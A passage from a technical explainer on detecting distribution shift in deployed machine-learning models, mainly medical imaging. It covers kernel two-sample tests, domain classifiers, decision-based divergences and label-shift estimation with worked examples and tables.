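∫ (g(x) − (p(x) − q(x)))² dx = ∫ g(x)² dx − 2 (E_p[g(x)] − E_q[g(x)]) + constant

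The integral of g² has an exact formula for bell curves. The two expectations are averages of g over the reference and deployment distributions, so sample averages can replace them. The constant does not depend on the weights, so it can be ignored when choosing them. The best weights are then found by solving b linear equations, usually with a small penalty that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Reshuffling the inputs gives a p-value, as with MMD.

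Squaring the difference in density gives little weight to rare inputs. The same is true for categories, where a rise from 1% to 3% adds 0.0004 to the sum of squared differences, as does a rise from 40% to 42%. The first rise adds 0.022 to the PSI, while the second adds only 0.001. The PSI therefore responds much more strongly when a rare kind of input becomes common, but chance variation in rare categories also disturbs it more easily.

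### Why many dimensions reduce sensitivity

The distance between two images combines the differences in all their pixels, including the many that a shift may not have changed. Suppose inputs have d independent features, each with a variance of 1, and a shift adds 1 to the average of one feature. The expected squared distance is 2d between two old inputs and 2d + 1 between an old input and a new one. These distances are 2 and 3 with one feature but 2,000 and 2,001 with 1,000 features, where an old and a new input are barely farther apart than two old ones. If γ is the median distance, MMD² falls from about 0.03 with ten features to 0.0004 with 1,000. The chance variation in the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly, so the same shift becomes harder to detect.

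Reddi and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where sensitivity fell at every bandwidth they tried. They also give two reasons why many researchers had believed that MMD works well in high dimensions. First, the error in estimating the MMD does not grow with the number of features, but a precise estimate is of little help if the true value is shrinking towards zero. Second, Gretton and colleagues had run a simulation in which the average of every feature moved, so the shift grew as they added features. Reddi and colleagues consider it fairer to keep the total information in the shift constant as features are added. Either case can be realistic in monitoring, since a new scanner may alter every pixel, while a small marker left on the skin alters only a few.

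### Choosing a representation

The usual remedy is to replace each input with a shorter list of numbers before running the test. This makes some shifts easier to detect, but it hides others because different inputs can produce the same list. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that shifts which leave the lists unchanged are very rare unless an adversary designs them. The risk of missing a shift depends on what information each way of shortening the input discards.

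Using raw pixels discards no information, but MMD is less able to detect a shift across so many pixels. Principal component analysis keeps the combinations of pixels along which the reference images vary most. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 32 such components account for about 80% of the variance. A shift confined to the remaining 20%, perhaps a change in fine texture, would leave the components unchanged. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and learns to reconstruct the image from it, so the code tends to preserve large structures better than tiny details. When Rabanser and colleagues combined each representation with MMD, codes from an untrained network with random weights performed best overall, so training is not always worthwhile.

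Embeddings from the deployed model emphasise whatever helped it predict outcomes in training. They can magnify a medically important change that affects few pixels, but may barely reflect a change in something the model learned to ignore. They can also change in ways that do not affect its predictions. A general model pretrained on other data and tasks may detect a wider range of changes. But *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that features borrowed from another task work only if they happen to capture the difference between the samples, which is hard to know in advance. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) also notes that MMD's sensitivity depends strongly on both the kernel and the representation.

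*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftLens, a system that uses the deployed model's embeddings of text, images or speech. DriftLens reduces the embeddings' dimensions with principal component analysis, then summarises them by their mean and covariance, as if they followed a multivariate normal distribution. It does this for the whole window and for each predicted class, to show which classes have changed most. It then measures the distance between these summaries and those of the reference data, and compares it with a threshold based on random windows of reference data.

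DriftLens outperformed earlier detectors in 11 of 13 test cases, and the distance it measured had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the amount of drift. Its main weakness is the normal approximation, which makes it unable to distinguish two sets of embeddings with the same mean and covariance, even if one forms a single cluster and the other forms several. Despite the paper's title, the method tests only for changes in the inputs, not for concept shift.

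### Learning the kernel from the data

A Gaussian kernel treats a given distance in the same way everywhere, but a small difference may matter in one region of the data and not in another. Liu and colleagues therefore train a neural network f to produce a kernel suited to the two samples:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(f(x), f(y)) + ε] × κ₀(x, y)

The Gaussian kernel κ compares the network's outputs, and the Gaussian kernel κ₀ compares the original inputs. The factor κ₀ keeps the similarity of very distant inputs low when the network maps them to similar outputs. The small positive number ε ensures that the kernel can distinguish any two different distributions, even if training goes badly.

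Training the kernel maximises MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which approximately maximises the test's sensitivity in large samples. The division is needed because multiplying the kernel by a large number would increase MMD² without improving the test. The method uses one part of each sample to train the kernel and the rest to calculate the statistic and its permutation p-value. If the same inputs were used for both, the kernel would fit chance differences between the samples and would have to be retrained for every reshuffle.

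Liu and colleagues applied the test to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect new photographs in the same way. Image classifiers are less accurate on the newer set, but an earlier test had found no significant difference between the images. With about 1,000 images from each set for training and another 1,000 for testing, the learned kernel detected a difference in 74% of tests, compared with 32% for a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was also tuned for sensitivity. The advantage depends on the data, and it was small on particle physics measurements, where the learned kernel detected a difference in 40% of tests and the Gaussian kernel in 38%, with 3,000 cases per sample. The method also uses part of each window for training, which is a serious drawback when new inputs arrive slowly. Training a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones is almost a special case of the same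 method.

Recent work still finds large gains from learned kernels on medical images. In simulations reported in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026), the deep-kernel test detected nearly every difference between sets of retinal scans, even at the smallest sample size, while tests with Gaussian kernels had low sensitivity. The images were outcomes, not inputs to a deployed model, so the result may not fully apply to monitoring.

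Other researchers are replacing the kernel. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) responds to the weakness of kernel methods in high dimensions by learning a projection of the data and comparing the projected samples by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one sample would have to move to match the other. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from image generators. The test pairs a random old input x with a random new input y and draws an arrow from x to y. If both come from the same distribution, each pair is as likely to occur in the reverse order, so the arrows through any given midpoint cancel out on average. A network learns where they fail to cancel, and the test uses held-out inputs to check whether the pattern is real. It was competitive on a range of data and did particularly well at distinguishing sets of images from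 different sources.

A p-value does not show what has changed. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) notes that earlier tests give some insight into how two groups differ but do not identify which parts of an individual image contribute most to the result.

### Computing cost

The table compares the work involved, where n is the total number of inputs in the two samples.

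| Method | Main work | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Sort the values of each feature | Slightly faster than n |
| Chi-squared and PSI | Count the cases in each category | n |
| MMD | Calculate the similarity of every pair | n² |
| Least-squares density difference | Compare each input with b centres and solve b equations | n, if b is fixed |
| Learned deep kernel | Train a network, then proceed as for MMD | n², plus training |
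| DriftLens | Calculate means and covariances of embeddings | n |

Single-feature tests must be run once for every feature. Tests on embeddings require passing each input through a network once, which the deployed model already does if the embeddings come from it. Greco and colleagues report that DriftLens takes less than 0.2 seconds regardless of the volume of data, and runs at least five times faster than the other detectors they tested.

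MMD needs about 2 million pairwise similarities for two samples of 1,000 inputs and 200 million for two samples of 10,000. A permutation test can reuse these similarities, but it must add them up again for every reshuffle. Rabanser and colleagues stopped using MMD beyond 1,000 deployment inputs because of this computation. Gretton and colleagues offer a version whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, though it needs more data to reach the same sensitivity. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) keeps the reshuffling but approximates the kernel calculations using a small set of representative points.

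*A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) changes the test statistic so that its distribution under the null hypothesis is known in advance. This change makes the test hundreds of times faster by removing the need to reshuffle the data, but it lowers the test's power by a factor of about √2. *A Semi-Supervised Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2026) extends the method to use additional unlabelled data, which increases its power in a range of settings, still without reshuffling.

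## How can a trained classifier reveal a shift?

If old and new inputs come from the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart will do no better than chance on held-out inputs. Accuracy above chance is therefore evidence of a shift. The user does not have to choose a kernel or distance measure in advance, because training finds features that separate the samples. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes the approach as widely used for high-dimensional data.

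### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the test in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of reference and deployment inputs, and label the reference inputs 0 and the deployment inputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into two halves.
3. Train a classifier on one half to predict the label. This is the domain classifier.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
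5. Calculate how likely such an accuracy would be if the classifier were only guessing.

The labels record only which sample an input came from, so the test needs no diagnoses. The classifier must be scored on the held-out half because a flexible classifier can memorise its training inputs and score almost 100% on them even when nothing has changed. The test can use any type of classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method, and *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) used random forests on 21 tabular datasets.

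Suppose a hospital compares 200 reference X-rays with 200 new ones. It trains a domain classifier on 100 of each and tests it on the other 200, of which the classifier gets 116 right. The accuracy is 0.58. Without a shift, each answer is like a coin toss, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The accuracy then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.0354, which gives

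z = (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.0354 = 2.26

The two-sided p-value is about 0.02, so the test raises an alarm at α = 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues use a two-sided test like this one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab count only accuracies above one half as evidence of a shift, which halves the p-value to about 0.01. This makes the test more sensitive, and it is reasonable because a shift should not push accuracy below chance.

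The accuracy also measures the size of the difference. At 0.58, the share of images that the classifier labels "new" is 16 percentage points higher among the new images than among the old ones, for example 58% against 42%. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses this kind of accuracy to bound the size of a shift. The true difference may be larger, since a better classifier might separate the samples more accurately.

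### The cost of splitting the data

More training images make the classifier more accurate, while more test images make a given accuracy more convincing. The two uses compete for the same data. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + ε and the test half contains n inputs, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation is

sensitivity ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z_α/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at α = 0.05. With a true accuracy of 0.58, the sensitivity is 48% with 100 test images, 73% with 200 and 94% with 400. Suppose the hospital instead trained on 300 of its 400 images, and this raised the true accuracy to 0.60. Only 100 images would remain for testing, so the sensitivity would fall from 73% to 64%.

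A classifier has little chance of detecting a shift from a very small window. If it trains on 20 inputs and is tested on another 20, it must classify at least 15 correctly to produce a one-sided p-value below 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues found that their domain classifier did badly with 100 new inputs or fewer, but caught up with other methods as the window grew.

The even split between training and testing is a convention. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, recommend it but note that it is not generally the best choice. For learned kernels, Liu and colleagues derived a bound on sensitivity that favours giving a smaller share of the data to training as the total grows. Training a classifier on each half and testing it on the other would use all the data, but the two results would depend on each other, so the usual p-value would be unreliable. Whatever the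 split, the user has to train a new domain classifier for every deployment window, as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt point out.

### What affects the result

Whether the test works can depend on the choice of network. Koch and colleagues trained domain classifiers to detect a fall in the quality of retinal photographs, using 1,000 training images from each sample. With 100 test images from each, a 50-layer network detected the shift in 81% of trials, an 18-layer network in 74%, and a network with four convolutional layers in 6%, which is about the rate expected from false alarms alone. Lopez-Paz and Oquab, by contrast, saw no significant gain from more flexible classifiers, though their data were mostly simpler.

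Image resolution matters when the shift lies in fine detail. When Koch and colleagues shrank the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels across, the 50-layer network's detection rate for the same fall in quality dropped from 81% to 45%. Its detection rate for a shift towards patients who also had other eye diseases dropped only from 100% to 94%.

The samples must also be balanced, or the test must allow for the imbalance. With 900 reference images and 100 new ones, a classifier that labels everything "old" is 90% accurate without having learned anything. The simplest remedy is to use only 100 of the reference images, chosen at random. Kübler and colleagues instead weight the errors during training, so that each new image counts nine times as much as each old one. They then compare the average score of each sample, which is not skewed by the imbalance in the way accuracy is.

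Leakage occurs when the data contain clues to an input's origin that have nothing to do with the patients. If the hospital stored its old X-rays in one file format and its new ones in another, the domain classifier could tell them apart by traces of compression. With a date field, it could separate them perfectly, since every new record has a later date. One precaution is to give the classifier exactly the features that the deployed model uses, as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt do. The classifier can then detect compression differences only if they also reach the deployed model.

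The retinal dataset contains about four images per patient, which can cause a different kind of leakage. If two images of one patient fall in different halves, the classifier can learn that patient's features from the first image and use them to label the second correctly, even when the population has not changed. The binomial calculation also overstates the evidence because it treats images of the same patient as independent. The hospital should therefore keep all images of a patient in the same half and, as with the mammograms, reshuffle them together in any permutation test.

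### Using scores instead of accuracy

Accuracy treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 as the same answer, "new". A test can keep this information by comparing the average score of the new inputs with that of the old ones:

T = (mean score of new inputs) − (mean score of old inputs)

A permutation test then gives the p-value. Kübler and colleagues emphasise that this takes little computation, because the software reshuffles the held-out scores without retraining the classifier.

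Testing the classifier's scores instead of its accuracy can help a lot when a shift affects only some inputs. Suppose a hospital has replaced a scanner that took 10% of its images, and the classifier gives every image from the new machine a score of 1 and every image from the old one a score of 0. The other 90% of images look the same as before, so they all score 0.5 and the classifier can only guess their labels. Its accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. With 200 test images, a test on accuracy detects this shift only about 40% of the time. The average score is 0.55 for new images and 0.45 for old ones, and the difference has a standard error of 0.021, so a test on scores detects the shift more than 99% of the time.

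The advantage of using scores instead of accuracy is smaller and less consistent on real data. Across four datasets, Liu and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 55% for tests based on a classifier's accuracy and 66% for tests based on the same classifier's scores, though accuracy did better at two of the six sample sizes they tried on particle physics data.

Both tests are closely related to MMD. Let f(x) be the classifier's raw score, positive when it favours one sample and negative when it favours the other. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the average scores equals the MMD for the kernel k(x, y) = f(x) f(y). If the kernel is instead 1/4 when both scores are positive and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the distance between the accuracy and one half, which is 0.08 in the X-ray example. A learned deep kernel is more flexible because training fixes only how inputs are compared,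 rather than a single scoring function as with a classifier, so the test can still find the best contrast between the samples in the test half.

It is disputed whether this flexibility is worth having. The deep kernel had the highest average sensitivity in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, but Koch and colleagues found classifiers better on retinal images. They suspect that engineers simply know more about training classifiers. Kübler and colleagues prove that ordinary training already aims at the right target, because the scoring function with the lowest squared error also gives the test on average scores its highest sensitivity in large samples. For balanced samples and suitably scaled scores, the relation is

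squared error = 0.25 / (1 + S²)

where S is the difference between the average scores divided by its standard error, after removing the effect of sample size. A classifier that gives every input a score of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 and an S of zero. Reducing the error on held-out inputs to 0.24 gives S = 0.20, which is enough for a sensitivity of about 89% with 200 test inputs. This result lets the user hand the training to automated software that tries many types of model and combines the best.

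The ideal score has a direct meaning. With balanced samples, it is the probability that an input x came from the new data:

h(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The odds h(x) / (1 − h(x)) therefore equal q(x) / p(x), the weight used in importance weighting. A score of 0.8 means that inputs like this one have become four times as common. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) notes that when the samples differ in size, the odds equal this ratio times a known constant, and uses this relation to build a test that approximates the likelihood ratio test. A real classifier only estimates these probabilities, so an overconfident one produces weights that are too extreme.

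### Inspecting the inputs behind an alarm

The domain classifier's scores can show a radiologist what to look for, which a p-value alone cannot. After the test detects a shift, Rabanser and colleagues show the user the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new data. In MNIST, many of these images were sixes, which led them to the difference in slant. For the other tests, they looked for inputs whose removal would greatly raise the p-value, but the results were unremarkable.

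The inputs at the bottom of the ranking, those most typical of the old data, show what has become rarer. If a clinic stops seeing children, for example, no new image will look unusual, but images of children should collect at the bottom.

For some classifiers, the user can also see which features matter most. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a classifier to separate research papers on statistical learning theory from papers on other subjects, and found that it relied on word stems such as "inequ" and "tight". In photographs of faces, the eyebrows, smile lines and lips best separated positive from negative expressions.

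A high score means only that inputs of this kind have become more common. The input may still be normal, and the deployed model's prediction for it may be correct. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling some of the top-ranked inputs to check. The ranking is meaningless without a significant test result, because a classifier will rank inputs even when the samples do not differ.

### Trivial differences

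A powerful domain classifier will use any difference that separates the samples, even an unimportant one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to measure the realism of image generators by testing whether a classifier could tell generated pictures of bedrooms and faces from real ones. Using raw pixels, the classifier separated the two almost perfectly, regardless of image quality, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. When the researchers replaced the pixels with embeddings from a network trained on ordinary photographs, the results began to distinguish good generators from poor ones.

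High accuracy shows that the samples are easy to tell apart, not that the change is important. A scanner update that prints a small logo in the corner of every X-ray could result in 100% accuracy, while a serious decline in image quality might result in only 60%. Embeddings can remove some trivial differences, but the user can't directly control which ones.

### Differences that would change a decision

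Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, let the user specify which differences count. The user defines a set of possible actions and a loss ℓ(x, a), the cost of action a when the input is x. A single action must serve every input, and H(p) is the lowest average loss that any action can achieve on the distribution p:

H(p) = min over a of E_p[ℓ(x, a)]

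The basic form of their H-divergence compares the best loss on an equal mixture of old and new inputs with the average of the best losses on each:

D = H((p + q)/2) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)]

It is never negative, because choosing a separate action for each distribution is at least as good as choosing one for both. It is zero exactly when the two distributions share a best action.

Suppose a hospital must choose one brightness setting for all its images, and the loss is the squared distance between the setting and an image's brightness. For reference images with values of 9, 10, 10 and 11, the best setting is 10 and the average loss is 0.5. If the new values are 13, 14, 14 and 15, the best setting for them is 14, also with an average loss of 0.5. The best single setting for both sets is 12, with an average loss of 4.5, so D = 4. The fault in the earlier MMD example produced values of 0, 1, 19 and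 20. The best setting for these is still 10, so D = 0, although MMD easily detected the change.

Other losses give other distances, including squared MMD. To test for a shift, Zhao and colleagues estimate D from the samples, then reshuffle the samples to obtain a p-value. They also used H-divergence to compare the weather of 1981–1999 with that of 2000–2019 around the world. One version measured how much is lost by growing the same crop in both periods instead of the best crop for each, and another did the same for energy production. The two versions gave different maps of where climate change matters most.

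The divergence can be zero even when the best action works less well than before. In the example of the faulty images, the average loss at a setting of 10 rises from 0.5 to 90.5. Zhao and colleagues define another version that subtracts the smaller of the two best losses instead of their average, which gives 45.5 − 0.5 = 45 here. This version responds to the rise in loss, but it would also equal 45 if the loss had fallen from 90.5 to 0.5. The example is an exception to their statement that every version is zero when the distributions share a best action.

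Both versions need a loss that depends only on the input and the action. For a model that diagnoses pneumonia, the loss also depends on whether the patient has the disease, which is unknown for unlabelled images.

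## What do the deployed model's own predictions reveal?

A deployed model's predictions can reveal how much the frequency of each outcome has changed, if the change is a label shift. The basic method is a two-sample test that compares the model's predictions for old and new inputs. Lipton and colleagues call it black-box shift detection because it needs only the model's outputs. For an X-ray, the test compares one or a few numbers directly related to the diagnosis instead of thousands of pixels.

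### From predictions to outcomes

Let ŷ be the class that the model predicts. Under label shift, the images within each class look the same as before, so the model makes the same errors at the same rates within each class. Only the mix of classes changes:

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

The rates p(ŷ = i | y = j) form the model's confusion matrix, which a hospital can estimate from labelled reference data that it did not use for training. Lipton and colleagues prove that the outcome frequencies have changed exactly when the prediction frequencies have, under three conditions:

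1. The shift is a label shift.
2. Every class in the new data also occurs in the reference data.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible, so two different sets of outcome frequencies never produce the same prediction frequencies.

If the outcome frequencies stay the same, the equations give the same prediction frequencies. If the prediction frequencies stay the same and the matrix is invertible, the outcome frequencies must also be unchanged, because the equations have only one solution.

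With two classes, the matrix is invertible unless the model flags the same share of ill and healthy people. Lipton and colleagues say that it is also invertible with more classes if the model predicts each class more often for its true members than for members of any other class. This is correct for three classes but can fail for four. Suppose a model labels half of every class correctly, splits its errors on classes 1 and 2 equally between 3 and 4, and splits its errors on classes 3 and 4 equally between 1 and 2. It then makes each prediction 25% of the time on a sample split equally between classes 1 and 2, and also on a sample split equally between classes 3 and 4, so the outcomes could change completely without affecting the prediction frequencies. The matrix is always invertible if the model labels more than half of every class correctly.

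Whether label shift is plausible depends on what the model predicts. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that it is a plausible assumption for many diagnostic tasks, because the disease causes the findings and its prevalence varies between populations. It is less plausible for forecasts of future events, where the patient's present characteristics influence the outcome.

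Even without label shift, a change in the predictions shows that the inputs have changed. But the inputs within a predicted class can change a great deal without affecting how often the model predicts that class.

### Hard predictions and full probabilities

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt describe two versions of the test. The hard version uses a chi-squared test to compare how often the model predicts each class in the reference and new data. If a model flags 27% of 1,000 reference patients and 34% of 1,000 new ones, the p-value is about 0.0007. The soft version runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each class's predicted probability and applies the Bonferroni correction.

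Hard predictions discard the model's confidence. Suppose a new scanner lowers the predicted probability from about 0.9 to about 0.6 for every patient with a positive prediction. With a threshold of 0.5, every hard prediction stays the same, so a test on the hard predictions detects nothing, while a test on the predicted probabilities detects the change easily.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10, including image noise, rotation and changes in class frequency. With 100 new images, the hard version detected 22% of the shifts and the soft version 47%. With 10,000, they detected 57% and 79%. The soft version was also the best detector in the study, although most of the shifts were not label shifts. Applying MMD to the whole probability vector, instead of testing each class separately, reduced detection at 100 images from 47% to 35%. The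 soft test needs no extra training, so a hospital can add it to a model already in use.

### Estimating the new outcome frequencies

The same equation can also measure the shift. Suppose a pneumonia model flags 90% of patients who have the disease, which is its diagnostic sensitivity, and clears 80% of those who do not, which is its specificity. At a prevalence of 10%, it flags

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.27

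or 27% of patients. It later flags 34%. If π is the new prevalence, label shift implies

0.34 = 0.90π + 0.20(1 − π)

which gives π = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20. The prevalence has therefore doubled, although the share of positive predictions rose by only a quarter.

With more classes, it is convenient to solve for the weights w_j = q(y = j) / p(y = j), which show how many times as common each class has become. Let C be the matrix of joint frequencies p(ŷ = i, y = j) in the reference data, and let μ be the vector of new prediction frequencies. Then

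μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ

In the example, the two equations are

0.34 = 0.09w₁ + 0.18w₀
0.66 = 0.01w₁ + 0.72w₀

where w₁ is the weight for pneumonia and w₀ the weight for no pneumonia. The solution is w₁ = 2 and w₀ = 0.89, which again gives a prevalence of 20%. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true weights as both samples grow, even if the model is biased or its probabilities are badly calibrated. They learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

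Dividing by 0.70 magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 new patients, the share of positive predictions has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the prevalence estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the hospital also estimates the model's error rates from 1,000 reference patients, the standard error of the prevalence estimate rises to about 2.8 points.

Because the error rates stay fixed under label shift, the hospital can also estimate the new accuracy as 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.82, up from 0.81. Accuracy rose only because the model is more accurate on ill patients than on healthy ones, and a larger share of patients is now ill. Flores and colleagues warn that, for this reason, comparing accuracies at different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

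### One change in predictions, two causes

The prevalence might instead have stayed at 10% while the model became worse at recognising healthy patients. If its specificity fell from 0.80 to 0.722, perhaps because of a new scanner, it would flag

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.278 × 0.90 = 0.34

or 34% of patients, just as before. Its accuracy would then fall to 0.74.

| | Reference data | Prevalence doubles | Specificity falls |
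|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Diagnostic sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 72.2% |
| Positive predictions | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 33% | 53% | 26% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 82% | 74% |

The hard predictions are the same in both cases, so no test on them can distinguish the two causes, however many patients the hospital observes. The estimator assumes label shift without testing for it, and it returns a prevalence of 20% in both cases.

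If the prevalence had doubled from 10% to 20%, Bayes' rule would multiply every patient's odds of pneumonia by (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25, so a predicted probability of 30% should become 49%. If the specificity had fallen instead, the same correction would raise the probabilities even though positive predictions had become less reliable.

The images may help to separate the explanations. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting each reference case by the estimated weight of its class, then comparing the weighted images with the new ones using a kernel method such as MMD. If label shift explains the change, any remaining difference should be within sampling error. A scanner that alters every image would probably leave a larger difference. But the comparison cannot separate two explanations that imply the same distribution of images, as in the earlier hazy patch example.

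A few labels would better distinguish higher prevalence from lower specificity. Among 50 randomly chosen patients with positive predictions, about 26 would have pneumonia if the prevalence had doubled, but only about 13 if the specificity had fallen.

### Maximum likelihood

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the model's probabilities instead of its hard predictions. They look for the class frequencies that make the new data most probable. Let f_i(x) be the model's probability for class i, p_i the reference frequency of that class and π_i the current estimate of its new frequency. Starting with π_i = p_i, the procedure alternates two steps:

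1. Adjust the probabilities of every new case to the current class frequencies:

   g_i(x) = (π_i / p_i) f_i(x) / Σ_j (π_j / p_j) f_j(x)

2. Average the adjusted probabilities g_i(x) over all new cases, and use the averages as the new π_i.

This procedure is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, so no round makes the new data less probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might stop at a local peak. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) that the log-likelihood is concave, so any peak is the highest one.

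In the pneumonia example, suppose the model gives every flagged patient a probability of 33.3% and every other patient 1.4%, and these probabilities match the reference data. When the model flags 34% of patients, the estimated prevalence rises from 10% to 12.2% after one round, 14.2% after two and 15.9% after three, and eventually settles at 20%. The confusion matrix gives the same answer, because a model with only two possible outputs provides no additional information.

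Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then applied them to data in which the rarer class made up 20% of cases. The table shows the estimated share of that class and the accuracy of the predictions.

| Dataset | Share estimated by EM | Share estimated by confusion matrix | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true share |
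|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM's estimate was closer to the true share on two of the three datasets. But the comparison may have been unfair to the confusion matrix, because Saerens and colleagues estimated the matrix from the training cases, on which a network usually looks more accurate than it is. Underestimating the false positives would make the estimated share too high, as it was on all three datasets.

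They also propose a test for whether the class frequencies have changed. Twice the gain in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are classes. In simulations with 1,000 new cases, the test was significant in every run with changed frequencies and in none of the ten runs without a change. Adjusting the model when nothing had changed reduced its accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Lipton and colleagues likewise recommend correcting a model only after detecting a shift.

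### Why maximum likelihood needs calibration

EM treats the model's outputs as true probabilities, so overconfidence can look like a shift. Suppose the pneumonia model gives every flagged patient a probability of 60%, although only a third of them are ill, and every other patient 1%. EM then estimates a prevalence of 24% when the true figure is still 10%, and 32% when it has risen to 20%. Estimates based on the confusion matrix are correct in both cases because they use the model's measured error rates instead of its stated probabilities.

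Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that maximum likelihood converges to the true weights if the model is canonically calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. Canonical calibration is stricter than calibrating each class separately. It means that, among all cases with the same vector of predicted probabilities, each outcome occurs as often as the vector indicates.

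Neural networks rarely meet this standard without adjustment. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on labelled reference data, which makes an overconfident model's predictions less extreme. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each class, which can correct a tendency to favour some classes over others. Alexandari and colleagues found that maximum likelihood with bias-corrected calibration outperformed both the confusion-matrix method and its regularised version across a range of datasets and shifts.

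Garg and colleagues attribute maximum likelihood's advantage over the confusion-matrix method to the detail in the model's probabilities. With calibrated probabilities, its mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. When they reduced the probabilities to the information in a hard confusion matrix, the two methods did about equally well.

Alexandari and colleagues also recommend replacing the recorded reference frequencies p_i with the model's average probabilities on reference data. For the overconfident pneumonia model, this replaces 10% with 17%, and EM then correctly finds no change when there has been none. It still underestimates a real change, giving pneumonia a weight of 1.5 when the true weight is 2. Evidence for the recommendation is mixed, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere found in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026)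 that the recorded frequencies worked better in their experiments.

### Regularised and incremental estimates

Small samples can produce extreme weights. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, therefore add a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1, which means no shift. One form of their method, RLLS, chooses the weights that minimise

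‖Cw − μ‖ + λ‖w − 1‖

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the new predictions, and λ sets the penalty's strength. A larger λ makes the estimate more stable but more likely to understate a real shift. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report that training a classifier with these weights improved its accuracy most when samples were small and shifts were large. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for adapting models when label shift holds only approximately, uses RLLS by default to estimate class frequencies.

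Zhang and colleagues update the class frequencies one case at a time. Their method, LEIP, first counts the classes among the model's most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining cases, from the most to the least confident prediction. For each one, it adjusts the probabilities to the current class frequencies, picks the most probable class and adds it to the count. Finally, it uses the resulting frequencies to adjust every prediction once more and counts the most probable classes.

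The method needs only the most probable class to be right after each adjustment, a weaker requirement than full calibration. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated weights, in thousandths, on CIFAR-10 under the most severe shift in the study's main comparison. The researchers used 2,500 labelled images for calibration and for the confusion matrix. Vector scaling is a more flexible calibration method that gives each class its own multiplier and constant.

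| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Vector scaling | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

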